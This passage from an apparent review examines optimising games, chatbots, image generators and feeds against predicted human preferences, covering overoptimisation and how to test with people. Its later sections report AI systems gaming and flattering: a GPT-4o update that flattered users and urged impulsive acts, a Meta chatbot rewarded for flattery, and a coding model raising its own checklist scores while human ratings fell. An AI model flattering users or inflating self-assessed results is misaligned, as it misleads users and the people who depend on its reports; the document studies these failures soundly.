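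Barthet and colleagues compared two searches. In each of fifty generations, the genetic algorithm kept the ten best tracks and recombined them into fifty new ones. The reinforcement-learning designer built tracks one piece at a time and kept an archive of promising partial tracks to extend. Both could place ten pieces (straights, curves, loops and bridges), and a path-finding program then closed the circuit with plain ones. The table gives the share of predicted changes that went in the target direction, averaged over ten runs. They also sorted players into groups and fitted the model to each group.

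| Target and players | Random tracks | Genetic algorithm | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, all players | 72.4% | 84.4% | 87.7% |
| Falling, all players | 66.4% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Rising, falling, rising, all players | 57.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% |
| Rising, "excited experts" | 50.7% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Falling, "excited experts" | 89.2% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| Rising, "unexcited experts" | 89.8% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
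| Falling, "unexcited experts" | 35.8% | 42.8% | 53.4% |

Both searches beat the random tracks in every comparison. On any one track, the shares of predicted rises and falls add up to 100%, but the random figures for all players add up to 138.8%, so they must describe different tracks, each picked as the best for its target. The result for the search is solid because this selection makes the random tracks a harder baseline than they appear.

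No person drove any of these tracks, and the percentages measure agreement between the arousal model's output and the target given to the search, not the model's accuracy.

The model also seems to be wrong about some players. The excited experts were the group whose reported arousal kept rising during the race, yet the model predicted rises for them in only about half of the windows, even on the random tracks picked for rising arousal. The unexcited experts' arousal mostly declined after the start, but the model predicted rises for them nearly everywhere. The paper's introduction says excited players are harder to calm, but its results show the opposite. Barthet and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes partly from the driver, which performs about as well as a beginner and can't reproduce how experts play. A mix-up of the group labels would also fit the numbers. Whatever the cause, a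 track optimised for experts with this model might have the opposite effect to the one the designer wanted.

The agent's driving is another problem. Tracks built to raise arousal had more loops and bridges than tracks built to lower it (5.1 against 3.8), and these pieces make the agent more likely to leave the road or crash. Barthet and colleagues acknowledge that these errors can contribute to the rise in arousal. The agent also ignores other cars and hits them where most people would avoid them. The search may therefore be finding tracks on which a clumsy driver crashes often, and a person who brakes before the loops would have a calmer race.

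All the training sessions took place on a single track layout, so the model has no data on how arousal differs between tracks, and the track is the only thing the generator controls. A nearest-neighbour model also doesn't indicate when an input is unlike its training data, because it always finds a nearest stored moment, however distant. Barthet and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether their results will reflect human feedback. Even if they do, the AGAIN traces record arousal and not general quality, as *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* cautions.

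### A formula for fun in *Super Mario*

The *Solid Rally* model learned from people's reports, but another line of work replaces the reports with a formula based on Koster's theory that fun comes from learning patterns. In *Experience-Driven PCG via Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Liu and Yannakakis (2021) trained a program to build *Super Mario Bros.* levels one segment at a time, rewarding it when a new segment differed moderately from the previous ones. They measured the difference by using KL divergence to compare how often each small pattern of tiles occurred in the segments, and aimed to keep it between 0.26 and 0.94. Three students played the game, but the researchers used their play only to measure how long a segment took.

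Wang, Liu and Yannakakis (2022), in *The Fun Facets of Mario*, refined the formula. It compares each new segment with the four before it. If D₁ is its difference from the last segment, D₂ its difference from the one before that, and so on, then

fun = Σ min{rₖ, 1 − |Dₖ − g|/g} / Σ rₖ

where g is the ideal difference and the limits rₖ are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The score is highest when every difference is near g. The limits make the formula stricter about the most recent segment, on the assumption that players gradually forget earlier ones. For tile patterns g is 0.1, which gives these scores when a segment differs equally from all four predecessors:

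| Difference from each earlier segment | Fun score |
|---|---|
| 0 (same mix of patterns) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −2 |

A second version applies the same formula to the path that a simulated player takes through each segment, with g set to 0.25. Neither version accounts for how hard the level is or what the player has learned. The formula measures moderate novelty, which matches Koster's idea of fun only if players can learn from moderately new segments.

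Wang and colleagues write that the ideal check would be to collect people's reports of fun. They instead took Nintendo's levels as the "ground truth" and compared 729 stretches of them with 1,000 random levels. Most of Nintendo's levels scored highly on both versions, while the random ones were scattered. This is weak support, because the researchers had chosen the values of g after trying several on these same two sets of levels, and because a formula can separate professional levels from random ones without ranking two professional levels correctly. They call their assumption about Nintendo's levels strong, since not every player enjoys every published level.

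The trained generators scored much higher than a random one. The generator trained on both versions of the score reached 0.975 out of 1 for tile patterns and 0.946 for play, compared with 0.493 and 0.536 for the random generator. The share of segments the simulated player couldn't finish fell from about 17% to 0.1%. This improvement is easier to accept without a human test, because a level that no competent player can finish is broken regardless of what makes games fun.

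When Wang and colleagues rewarded only variety in play, the score for play reached 0.938, but they found the resulting levels monotonous to look at. They noticed this because they had a second measure and looked at the levels.

They also tested levels optimised with one simulated player on the others. The runner finishes as quickly as possible, the killer hunts enemies, and the collector goes after coins. Levels optimised with the runner were almost always playable for the runner, but the killer failed on 68% of their segments and the collector on 47%. The killer's score for variety of play on these levels was 0.465, against 0.945 for the runner. So a generator can fit its levels so closely to one simulated player that others often fail on them, and people differ from all three programs in more ways than the programs differ from each other.

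The formula also personalised levels in an odd way. The generator trained with the collector placed fewer coins than the one trained with the runner, and the generator trained with the killer placed fewer enemies. Wang and colleagues explain that many coins send the collector on very different paths, which pushes the variety above its ideal range. A person who loves collecting coins may not think a level with fewer of them is better.

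*Fun as Moderate Divergence* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a later study in which more than 90 people played these games. Moderate variety in levels and play was highly consistent with what participants found fun, but the generators only partly matched the experience each type of player preferred, and only for some players. The formula matched players' judgements better than the levels optimised for it matched their preferences. This would be expected if the measure is reasonable on ordinary content but the search or the simulated player introduces errors.

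### Card games revised for simulated players

In PREFER, Chai and colleagues use language models at every stage. The system revises the rules of a card game to suit one of the five player types from MeepleLM, such as the Thrill Seeker or the System Purist. A language model acting as that type plays the game. In separate calls, a language model acting as the same type then rates the record of play from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities from the PXI and CORGIS, and gives an overall preference from 1 to 10.

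A linear model for each type predicts the preference from the 12 ratings, and its weights determine what to change. For the Thrill Seeker in *Crazy Eights*, the weight on cognitive challenge is −0.72, so the model predicts that lowering it by one point would raise the preference by 0.72. PREFER first tries to change the quality with the largest weight. One call proposes a new rule, the system writes and checks the code, and the simulated player plays the new version. PREFER accepts the version if the chosen quality moved in the right direction by at least 0.25 and the predicted preference rose. After up to three failed attempts, it revises one of them using feedback. If that also fails, it keeps the original game.

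Chai and colleagues tested the linear models on 91 games, always leaving the games being compared out of the fitting. The models put 82.0% of pairs in the same order as the simulated players did. A single model that ignored the player type matched the players' order on 81.3% of pairs, so including the type hardly helped to order the games, though it did help to predict the size of the rating. The models that guided the revisions were older and fitted to only 49 games, so their accuracy may differ from 82.0%.

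The main experiment covered 30 games and five player types, or 150 cases. The average preference rose from 2.927 to 3.333 on a scale where 3 means "unlikely to replay" and 5 is neutral. The best rival method reached 3.053. Chai and colleagues describe their result as 9.2% better than the rival's, but the difference is 0.28 points.

The gain was also uneven, at 1.167 points for the Thrill Seeker, 0.400 for the Efficiency Essentialist, 0.267 for the Social Lubricator, 0.133 for the System Purist and 0.067 for the Narrative Architect. The Thrill Seeker accounts for more than half of the total, and without it the average gain is 0.22. The rating rose in 39 cases, fell in four and stayed the same in 107. PREFER had kept the original rules in 47 of those 107 cases and accepted new rules in the other 60.

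An appendix tests other acceptance rules on a pool of 143 working revisions. Accepting all of them would have raised the average by 0.420, slightly more than PREFER's 0.407, but 12 cases would have got worse instead of four. Accepting every revision with a higher predicted preference, whether or not the chosen quality had moved, would have raised it by 0.480. The linear model was useful as a filter, but also requiring the chosen quality to move seems to have done more harm than good. Most of the pool had already passed PREFER's own rule, however, so these figures can't show how that rule compares with accepting revisions at random.

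No people played or rated the games. Chai and colleagues state that the five player types are language-model agents and leave human players to future studies. They don't name the model behind these agents, so it's unclear whether one model plays, rates the qualities and gives the preference. The same character does all three, and the linear model learns from that character's ratings. For example, if the underlying model overrates games that end with a narrow win, this bias could affect every stage.

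The evaluation avoids the most obvious form of circularity, because the acceptance rule uses the predicted preference and the actual rating comes from a later call that doesn't receive the 12 scores. But that rating is based on a single playthrough, apparently the same one that got the revision accepted. If the simulated player was dealt a lucky hand, it may have raised both the 12 scores and the preference. Taking the median of three ratings doesn't correct for this, because all three are based on the same hand. Replaying each accepted game with newly shuffled cards would remove this error without involving people.

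Another inexpensive check would be to use different models as raters. Chai and colleagues separately had five language models from different companies rate the same recorded games, without assigning them a character to play. They found no clear sign that models favoured games played by their own family, which reduces one concern about circular evaluation. The raters broadly agreed on which games were good but could differ widely on individual ones. For one 13–0 win, GLM gave a 7, citing smooth progress, while Qwen gave a 2, citing lack of challenge. An average gain of 0.4 points from one rater could therefore easily disappear with another.

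A human tester might catch a flaw in one of the paper's examples. For the Thrill Seeker, PREFER revised *Crazy Eights* so that a player who can't play a card may draw up to three and can stop after each one. A player who goes bust has to bury her most valuable card. The simulated player's preference rose from 2 to 6. But the object of *Crazy Eights* is to get rid of cards, so the penalty partly helps the player. A person who plays a few rounds may notice this and stop finding the draw exciting.

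### Using models to narrow the candidates

The best defence of these studies is that a search can discard most of the bad candidates with little compute, and people can then test the few that remain before a game is released. Suppose one random level in twenty is good. A studio would have to playtest 45 levels to have a 90% chance of finding a good one. If a filter raises the share of good levels to one in five, 11 playtests are enough, which is about three-quarters fewer even though four in five of the levels that pass the filter are still bad.

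This argument holds only if the filter raises the share of levels that people judge to be good, which it may not. *AAAWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which coding models build browser games based on commercial ones, measured what happens when it doesn't. GPT-6 Astra built games for 15 tasks and then revised them three times, using two coding tools. In one condition, it received the results of an automated 41-item checklist that tested whether the game's functions worked. GPT-6 Astra also ran the checklist, so it was testing its own games.

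| Feedback used for the revisions | Change in checklist score | Change in human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist results | +3.49 and +4.45 | −3.72 and −2.97 |
| Fixed instructions, no feedback | +1.79 and +2.81 | +0.13 and −0.62 |
| Players' ratings and comments | +3.55 and +2.30 | +5.19 and +4.93 |

Scores are out of 100, and the two figures in each cell are for the two tools. Games revised with checklist feedback scored higher on the checklist but got lower ratings from people. Revision alone doesn't explain the decline, because human ratings hardly changed for games revised with fixed instructions. If the researchers had reported only the checklist scores, checklist feedback would have looked successful. *AAAWorld* names two other benchmarks, PlaytestArena's Play2Code and A2Z GameSpec-Bench, that rely on automated evaluators for both feedback and final assessment.

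The checklist was a poor filter from the start, as its scores correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.174 across 979 games). A model trained on human ratings did much better. Using recordings of people playing games it hadn't been trained on, it ordered 77% of pairs correctly, and a smaller version ordered about 70% correctly when it played the games itself. These figures cover only pairs whose human scores were clearly different, and nobody had optimised the games against the model. They are still reasonable grounds for using such a model to choose which games to playtest, whereas a high score from a model that hasn't been checked against human ratings is not.

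The most direct evidence for the defence would come from a blind test in which people play three sets of levels: those the search ranked highest, random playable levels, and levels the search rejected. If people like the top-ranked levels no more than the random ones, the search has saved no playtests. The rejected levels are needed because a filter can also discard the best candidates.

Biemer and Cooper made part of this comparison in *Evaluating the impact of MDP-based level assembly on player experience* (2025). Their program assembles levels from ready-made segments, which it chooses using a reward and the player's performance so far. They had previously tested it only with simulated players. Here they compared a reward based on predicted difficulty and enjoyment with a much simpler one based on how far along the progression a segment was. They recruited 160 people for each of two games,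 about 40 per condition. None of the players' answers about their experience differed significantly between the two rewards in either game. This isn't very surprising, since the predictions for *DungeonGrams* came from the models in their earlier study, where the enjoyment model was no more accurate than predicting the average every time. But tests with simulated players couldn't have shown that the more elaborate reward was unnecessary.

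Evidence for a method like PREFER would have to show that simulated players can predict how changes to a game will affect people's judgement of it. A simulated player might rank existing games much as people do and still mispredict the effect of a new rule. Researchers could take revisions that people have already compared with the originals, have simulated players make the same comparisons, and check whether the predicted gains match the real ones. Survey researchers already have material for this kind of test. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which reviews ways to validate language-model simulations, includes work that simulated 70 preregistered survey experiments.

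Testing the optimised games on people would take far less time than having people play every candidate during the search. In the *Solid Rally* study, the genetic algorithm could score up to 300,000 tracks over all its runs, which would take people about 10,000 hours to drive at two minutes each. Twenty people could drive the best track for each of the 12 combinations of target and player group, plus 12 random tracks, in 16 hours between them.

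## Optimising chatbots, images and feeds for what users prefer

Game researchers often struggle to find players for a test, but the companies behind chatbots and social media feeds have millions of users and can compare two versions of a product within days. However, they mostly lack reports of what users experienced. Their logs contain clicks, messages, choices and ratings of single items, so they train models to predict these and then optimise the predictions. Each signal may partly reflect the user's experience, but other things also affect the signal.

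| Signal | Part of the experience it could record | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Satisfaction with an exchange at the moment of rating | Being agreed with, and who bothers to rate |
| Choice between two replies or images | Which one makes the better first impression | Length and style |
| Time spent, or sending another message | The pull to continue | Habit, confusion, and how fast the product responds |
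| Survey answer about an item | A considered judgement of whether it was worth seeing | The wording, and how people like to see themselves |

A company can't survey people about every item, so it would optimise predicted survey answers, which adds the model's errors to the survey's.

### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used engagement data to select its chatbot's replies. The chatbot generates four replies to each message and sends the one that a small reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-n. The company trained the reward models on users' behaviour in past conversations. One predicted whether the user would carry on talking after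 a reply, another whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing a button for a new one, and a third whether both would happen.

The researchers gave each version its own group of new users and followed them for 30 days. The table compares each group with users of the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention is the share of users who were active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Messages per conversation | Replies rejected | Retention |
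|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User keeps the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version trained on continuation lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Each retention figure has an uncertainty of about 4.5 points, and the gap between the first two is about twice their combined uncertainty, so it is probably real. A reply that prolongs a conversation evidently does not always bring the user back the next month. Kleinberg and colleagues drew the same distinction between wanted and unwanted items in a feed.

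Conversation length also depends on things other than the replies. It fell by 3% when the researchers added a one-second delay. Star ratings, the only direct judgement that Chai collected, were of little use at the top of the scale because 84% of rated replies got the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with an uncertainty of 2.5 points. One that predicted ratings of three or more stars lengthened them by 9.8%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding excellent ones.

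Choosing from sixteen replies instead of four made conversations another 13.6% longer, with no sign of decline within that range. But the reward model predicted whether users would continue the conversation, which is almost the same thing as conversation length, so measuring length would be slow to reveal a problem. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and return more often, and they didn't ask users whether they had enjoyed themselves. The paper also has placeholder letters in place of some figures, which is a reason to treat its smaller results with caution.

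*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and the main reward model learned from their choices. Before adopting a new version, Meta ran an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users while others kept the old one. The two outcomes were how regularly people used the chatbot over a week (breadth) and how much its users chatted with it (depth).

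Seven of the eight versions released to the public improved on the one before. Version 11 raised depth by 18.2% and version 14 raised it by 11.2%. The exception was version 12, which hardly changed breadth and lowered depth by 2.9%. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from Meta's own testers, the figure was only 43.7%.

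The score was at its highest just as the outcome fell, which is how overoptimisation would be expected to look in a product in use. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, and treat a large gap between the two sets of conversations as a warning. But the 65% limit is based on a single failure. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most versions, which the team later reduced, though emoji use had already jumped in the successful version 11. The outcome that fell measured behaviour, so nobody knows whether the people who talked less to version 12 enjoyed it less.

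The reward model behind these gains was not very accurate. In one experiment, a model trained on annotators' choices matched a single annotator's choice about 60% of the time. On pairs where three annotators agreed, it matched their choice about 71% of the time. Without that training, the figures were 59% and 67%. The steady gains are consistent with the earlier result that, when errors are well behaved, any model better than chance is worth optimising a little.

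Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict thumbs-ups and whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. They decided against using either as a direct target because of problems with the thumbs-ups. Users tended to give one at the end of a conversation, where the chatbot often flatters them and wishes them good night, so the model learned to favour flattery. They often gave none to a useful clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so the model favoured long answers over questions. The share of thumbs-ups also differed between romantic role-play and requests for images, so a model could predict them well by recognising the kind of conversation, without evaluating the reply.

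Correcting the reward model doesn't remove every such habit. When the team deleted all emojis from the reward model's input, the chatbot's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because it copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

A chatbot is sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them excessively. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

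OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added one based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no figures, so it is unknown how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

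The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they complained mostly about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

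By the second day after the full release, OpenAI could tell from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It first changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, then restored the previous version of the model. It also added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

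A larger A/B test of the same kind would probably only have confirmed that users approved of the chatbot. Testers who talked to it at length had noticed something that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could not show.

### Approval now and judgement later

Researchers have since compared people's immediate approval of chatbots with what happens to those people afterwards. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers the shortest interval between the two. In this study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. For some participants, the chatbot endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and for others it did not.

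People who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger among another 804 people, who read a scenario and a single reply.

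These results show that people can rate a reply highly even when it makes them less willing to make amends. They don't establish that the participants were worse off, since some may have been in the right and nobody followed up with them a month later. The high ratings may also have accurately reflected the participants' experience, because it is pleasant to be told that one behaved well. If so, any harm came from the conversation's later consequences.

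Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigning 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the chatbot more or less inclined to behave like a friend by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, at different strengths, to the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and confided in the user, while the cool ones were formal and distant. The table gives the warm versions' lead over the cool ones on scales from 0 to 100.

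| What participants reported | Lead of the warm versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | 11 points |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 points |
| How helpful it was, whole month | 0.2 points |
| Feeling understood, whole month | 10.3 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |

The warm versions' lead in engagement shrank as people tired of them and got used to the cool ones. Sadness at parting grew over the month, and faster with the warm versions, while the sense of being understood declined. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a divergence between wanting and liking. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimate that warmth added about one such person for every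 23 exposed to it.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, of the kind companies use in training, overestimate long-term approval. Their figures support this, since one version's lead in the first session was nearly three times its later lead. But the first session correctly predicted which version people would find more engaging at the end. The interpretation of sadness as a sign of dependence is less secure, because the increase came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something good without depending on it.

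Moderately warm versions did best on engagement, and the warmest put people off. If a generator had learned from cool and moderate examples that warmer is better, and then produced versions warmer than any of them, people would have liked those versions less. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and in this case there are human ratings on both sides of the peak.

### Images

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture that fits the prompt remains. To train one on human preference, researchers show people two images made from the same prompt and ask which is better. They fit a preference model to the answers with the same logistic formula that game researchers use for levels. The generator then makes new images, the preference model scores them, and training makes the sequences of steps that led to high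 scores more likely.

*When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026) reviews methods for optimising image generators for human preferences. Some change the generator permanently, while others leave it unchanged and steer the removal of noise towards a higher score each time someone requests an image. Developers often combine scores for beauty, realism and fit to the prompt using fixed weights, though the importance of each to a user differs between a poster and a passport photograph.

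A choice between two images can show which is more pleasing at a glance, but it gives little information about whether the image served its purpose or would still please after a hundred more like it. Excessive stylisation is a common fault of generators trained on such choices. If people comparing small images tend to pick the one with richer colour and more dramatic light, the generator will apply that preference to every request, including one for a dull photograph of an office, even though the preference may be real but slight.

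Loss of variety is the other typical fault, and it can occur even when the preference model is perfect. Suppose a generator answers a prompt with photographs, watercolours and line drawings equally often. In any pair, 60% of people prefer the photograph to either alternative, and they divide evenly between the other two. The logistic formula then gives photographs a score 0.405 higher than the rest. Training commonly maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original generator, so a smaller β means harder optimisation. The best solution gives each image x the probability

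p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × e^(s(x)/β)

where p₀(x) is its original probability and s(x) is its score.

| β | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | 33% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

If the same preferences decided a choice among all three styles, 43% of people would pick the photograph. At β = 0.1, almost everyone gets a photograph, although 57% would have chosen another style. Training on the average score turns a modest lead into near-uniformity even though the preference model is accurate. In the same way, the sixty players who slightly preferred level A would have outvoted the forty who loved B.

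To measure when further training stops helping, people would have to compare images from successive stages of training. They would also have to judge sets of images as well as single ones, because a single image cannot show a lack of variety. Yan and Cheng point out that researchers often use automated scores instead, and that these may share the assumptions of the score the researchers optimised.

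### Feeds ranked by engagement or by stated preference

A feed chooses from existing posts instead of generating new ones, but the loop is otherwise similar. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking program predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying, sharing or staying on it for two minutes. In earlier randomised experiments at the company, people spent more time on Twitter with this ranking than with tweets in chronological order.

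For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's program would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, so they could not tell which set a tweet came from. They reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

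Compared with the most recent tweets, those the program picked for engagement expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Readers reported that the program's selection made them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, since platforms keep the rankings that bring people back. Readers did not prefer the program's selection of political tweets to the most recent ones.

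Engagement ranking increased use and made the experience more intense, in both pleasant and unpleasant ways. The comparison is fairly clean because both sets of tweets reflect the accounts that users had chosen to follow. However, the most recent tweets came only from those accounts, while the ranking program could also pick from others.

The researchers then built a third timeline from the same tweets, choosing those each person had said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's views. Favouring such tweets resembles sycophancy, and here it would have come from readers' considered answers to a direct question.

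No one used this third timeline as a feed, so the study did not measure its effect on time spent or how an evening of such tweets would feel. It also used people's actual answers to choose from about twenty tweets, whereas a platform would have to predict the answers and choose from thousands. The improvement from stated preferences was therefore found with very light optimisation and no prediction error. A feed optimised hard against a model of survey answers might select posts that people feel they *ought* to want.

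### Whether better preference data can close the gap

On one view, preferences are the best available guide to what people value, and better data will make the two match more closely. Users know things about their own lives that no designer does, and they have goals besides a pleasant experience. A novelist, for example, may want blunt criticism of her book. When optimising for approval makes a chatbot worse, supporters of this view would say that the company asked too few people, asked them too early or asked the wrong question. They would have the company improve how it asks, because if it overrules its users it has to substitute its own opinion for theirs.

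The opposing view is that choices depend on many things besides experience, so collecting more choices of the same kind can't isolate the experience. Suppose one reply is duller than another but longer, and so looks more thorough. If the dullness lowers the log-odds of choosing it by 1 and the length raises them by 1.5, people will choose the duller reply 62% of the time. A model trained on a million comparisons will estimate this 62% much more precisely than one trained on a thousand. It will then model people's choices accurately, but a generator that optimises it will write long, dull replies.

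The Chai and Meta results mostly support this second argument. Continuing a conversation was a poor guide to returning, and Meta's thumbs-up model had learned from farewells. The A/B test of GPT-4o also supports it, since users approved of the model and OpenAI still regretted the release. Cheng and colleagues' experiment is often relevant to a different dispute, because the approval there may have matched people's experience but not their longer-term interests, which even perfect measurement of experience would not have prevented.

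Other findings favour the first view, if "better data" means different questions and not just more answers. In each case, the correction came from the users themselves. Chai got its best retention by combining two signals. Kirk and colleagues found the overestimate of warmth by asking the same people again, and Milli and colleagues found a less hostile timeline by asking people what they wanted to see.

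In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements or take decisions out of their hands. Severe cases were rare, and Anthropic estimates that the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. But among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these effects got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, so training a chatbot directly on the ratings would reward such conversations.

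Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to make the chatbot take over a user's judgement, and used the preference model to pick from up to 32 replies. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chatbot took over the user's judgement. Preferences collected with more care therefore seem safer than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though they did not correct the problem. The researchers acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, in which case the users were getting what they wanted.

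People sometimes withdrew their approval later. Those who appeared to have sent messages that Claude had drafted in personal matters gave below-average ratings, and some wrote that "it wasn't me". This comparison is partly circular, because the program that identified such cases often relied on expressions of regret. People who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them kept giving above-average ratings. Asking them again later would not have helped, because they still believed what the chatbot had told them.

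## Testing optimised content with human players

The studio with the jumping game has far fewer players than a chatbot company, but it can ask them directly how its levels compare. It needs to measure the gap between the reports its model predicts and the reports people give, and see how that gap changes as the generator searches harder. If it tests only the finished levels and players dislike them, it can't tell whether the model's predictions were poor from the start or became poor only when the search went too far.

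### Comparing several strengths of search

The studio first generates levels with several amounts of optimisation. It might keep the best of 10 levels, the best of 100 and the best of 1,000, and also run a long evolutionary search. It repeats each run about twenty times, because a single level could be good or bad by luck. For comparison, it adds twenty random levels from the same generator and twenty human-made levels that no player has seen. If it removes unfinishable levels from one group, it has to remove them from every group.

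Each player compares a level from one of these groups with a random level and says which was more fun. A program picks the pair and the order, and neither the player nor the person running the session knows where the levels came from. Half the players start with the random level, because the children who rated Bug-Smasher favoured whichever game they had just played.

The logistic formula turns the difference between two levels' scores into a prediction of which one a player will choose. If a best-of-100 level scores 1.1 higher than its random opponent, the predicted chance that a player chooses it is 1/(1 + e^−1.1), or 75%. If players choose such levels only 64% of the time, the prediction is 11 percentage points too high. The studio plots one point for each optimisation strength, with the predicted share on one axis and the reported share on the other. Points on the diagonal show correct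 predictions.

Points will usually drift below the diagonal as the search gets stronger. This is harmless while the reported share keeps rising, but overoptimisation begins where that share starts to fall. The human-made levels provide a check because they were chosen without using the model. If the model's predictions are wrong for those levels too, the search is not the only cause of the error.

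In *AAAWorld*, the automated checklist predicted players' ratings poorly overall and even worse among the games it scored highest. The correlation was 0.025 among the 715 games that scored at least 80 out of 100, and −0.078 among the 429 that scored at least 90. Some weakening is normal when scores cover a narrower range, but the checklist would still have been of almost no use to a studio choosing between the highest-scoring games.

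Testers should be people whose answers did not shape the content. In *AAAWorld*, players rated games revised with player feedback above games revised with checklist results, by 8.9 points with one coding tool and 7.9 with the other. But 159 of the 420 final ratings of the player-feedback games came from people who had earlier given feedback on the same game. When the researchers excluded such people from both groups, the leads fell to 3.7 and 5.0 points. The revisions may have suited those players' tastes, or people may rate a game more generously when it has adopted their suggestions.

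### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose the studio wants an 80% chance of detecting a 60 to 40 preference for the optimised levels if it exists (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if players have no preference. It counts only decisive answers, in which the player names one level as more fun.

With n answers and no real preference, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.5 × 0.5/n), or 0.5/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a preference for the optimised levels when the share exceeds 0.5 by 1.96 of these standard errors. If the true share is 0.6, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/n), or 0.49/√n. For the observed share to pass the threshold 80% of the time, the threshold must be 0.84 of these standard errors below 0.6. Both conditions hold when

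0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.6 − 0.84 × 0.49/√n

Collecting the terms gives 0.1 × √n = 0.98 + 0.41, so √n is about 13.92 and n is about 194. Detecting a 70% preference takes about 47 decisive answers, while detecting a 55% preference takes about 780.

Two in five of the Bug-Smasher comparisons were ties. At that rate, the studio would need 323 comparisons to get 194 decisive ones. The Bug-Smasher test had 30 decisive answers, split 18 to 12. A test of that size would detect a true 60% preference only about 18% of the time.

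The figure of 194 comparisons also assumes independent answers. If each player makes four comparisons, and answers from the same player correlate at 0.2, the studio needs 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many, or about 310 comparisons from 78 players. It needs that many at every strength it tests. Correcting strictly for four tests raises the requirement from 194 to 276 before the adjustment for correlated answers.

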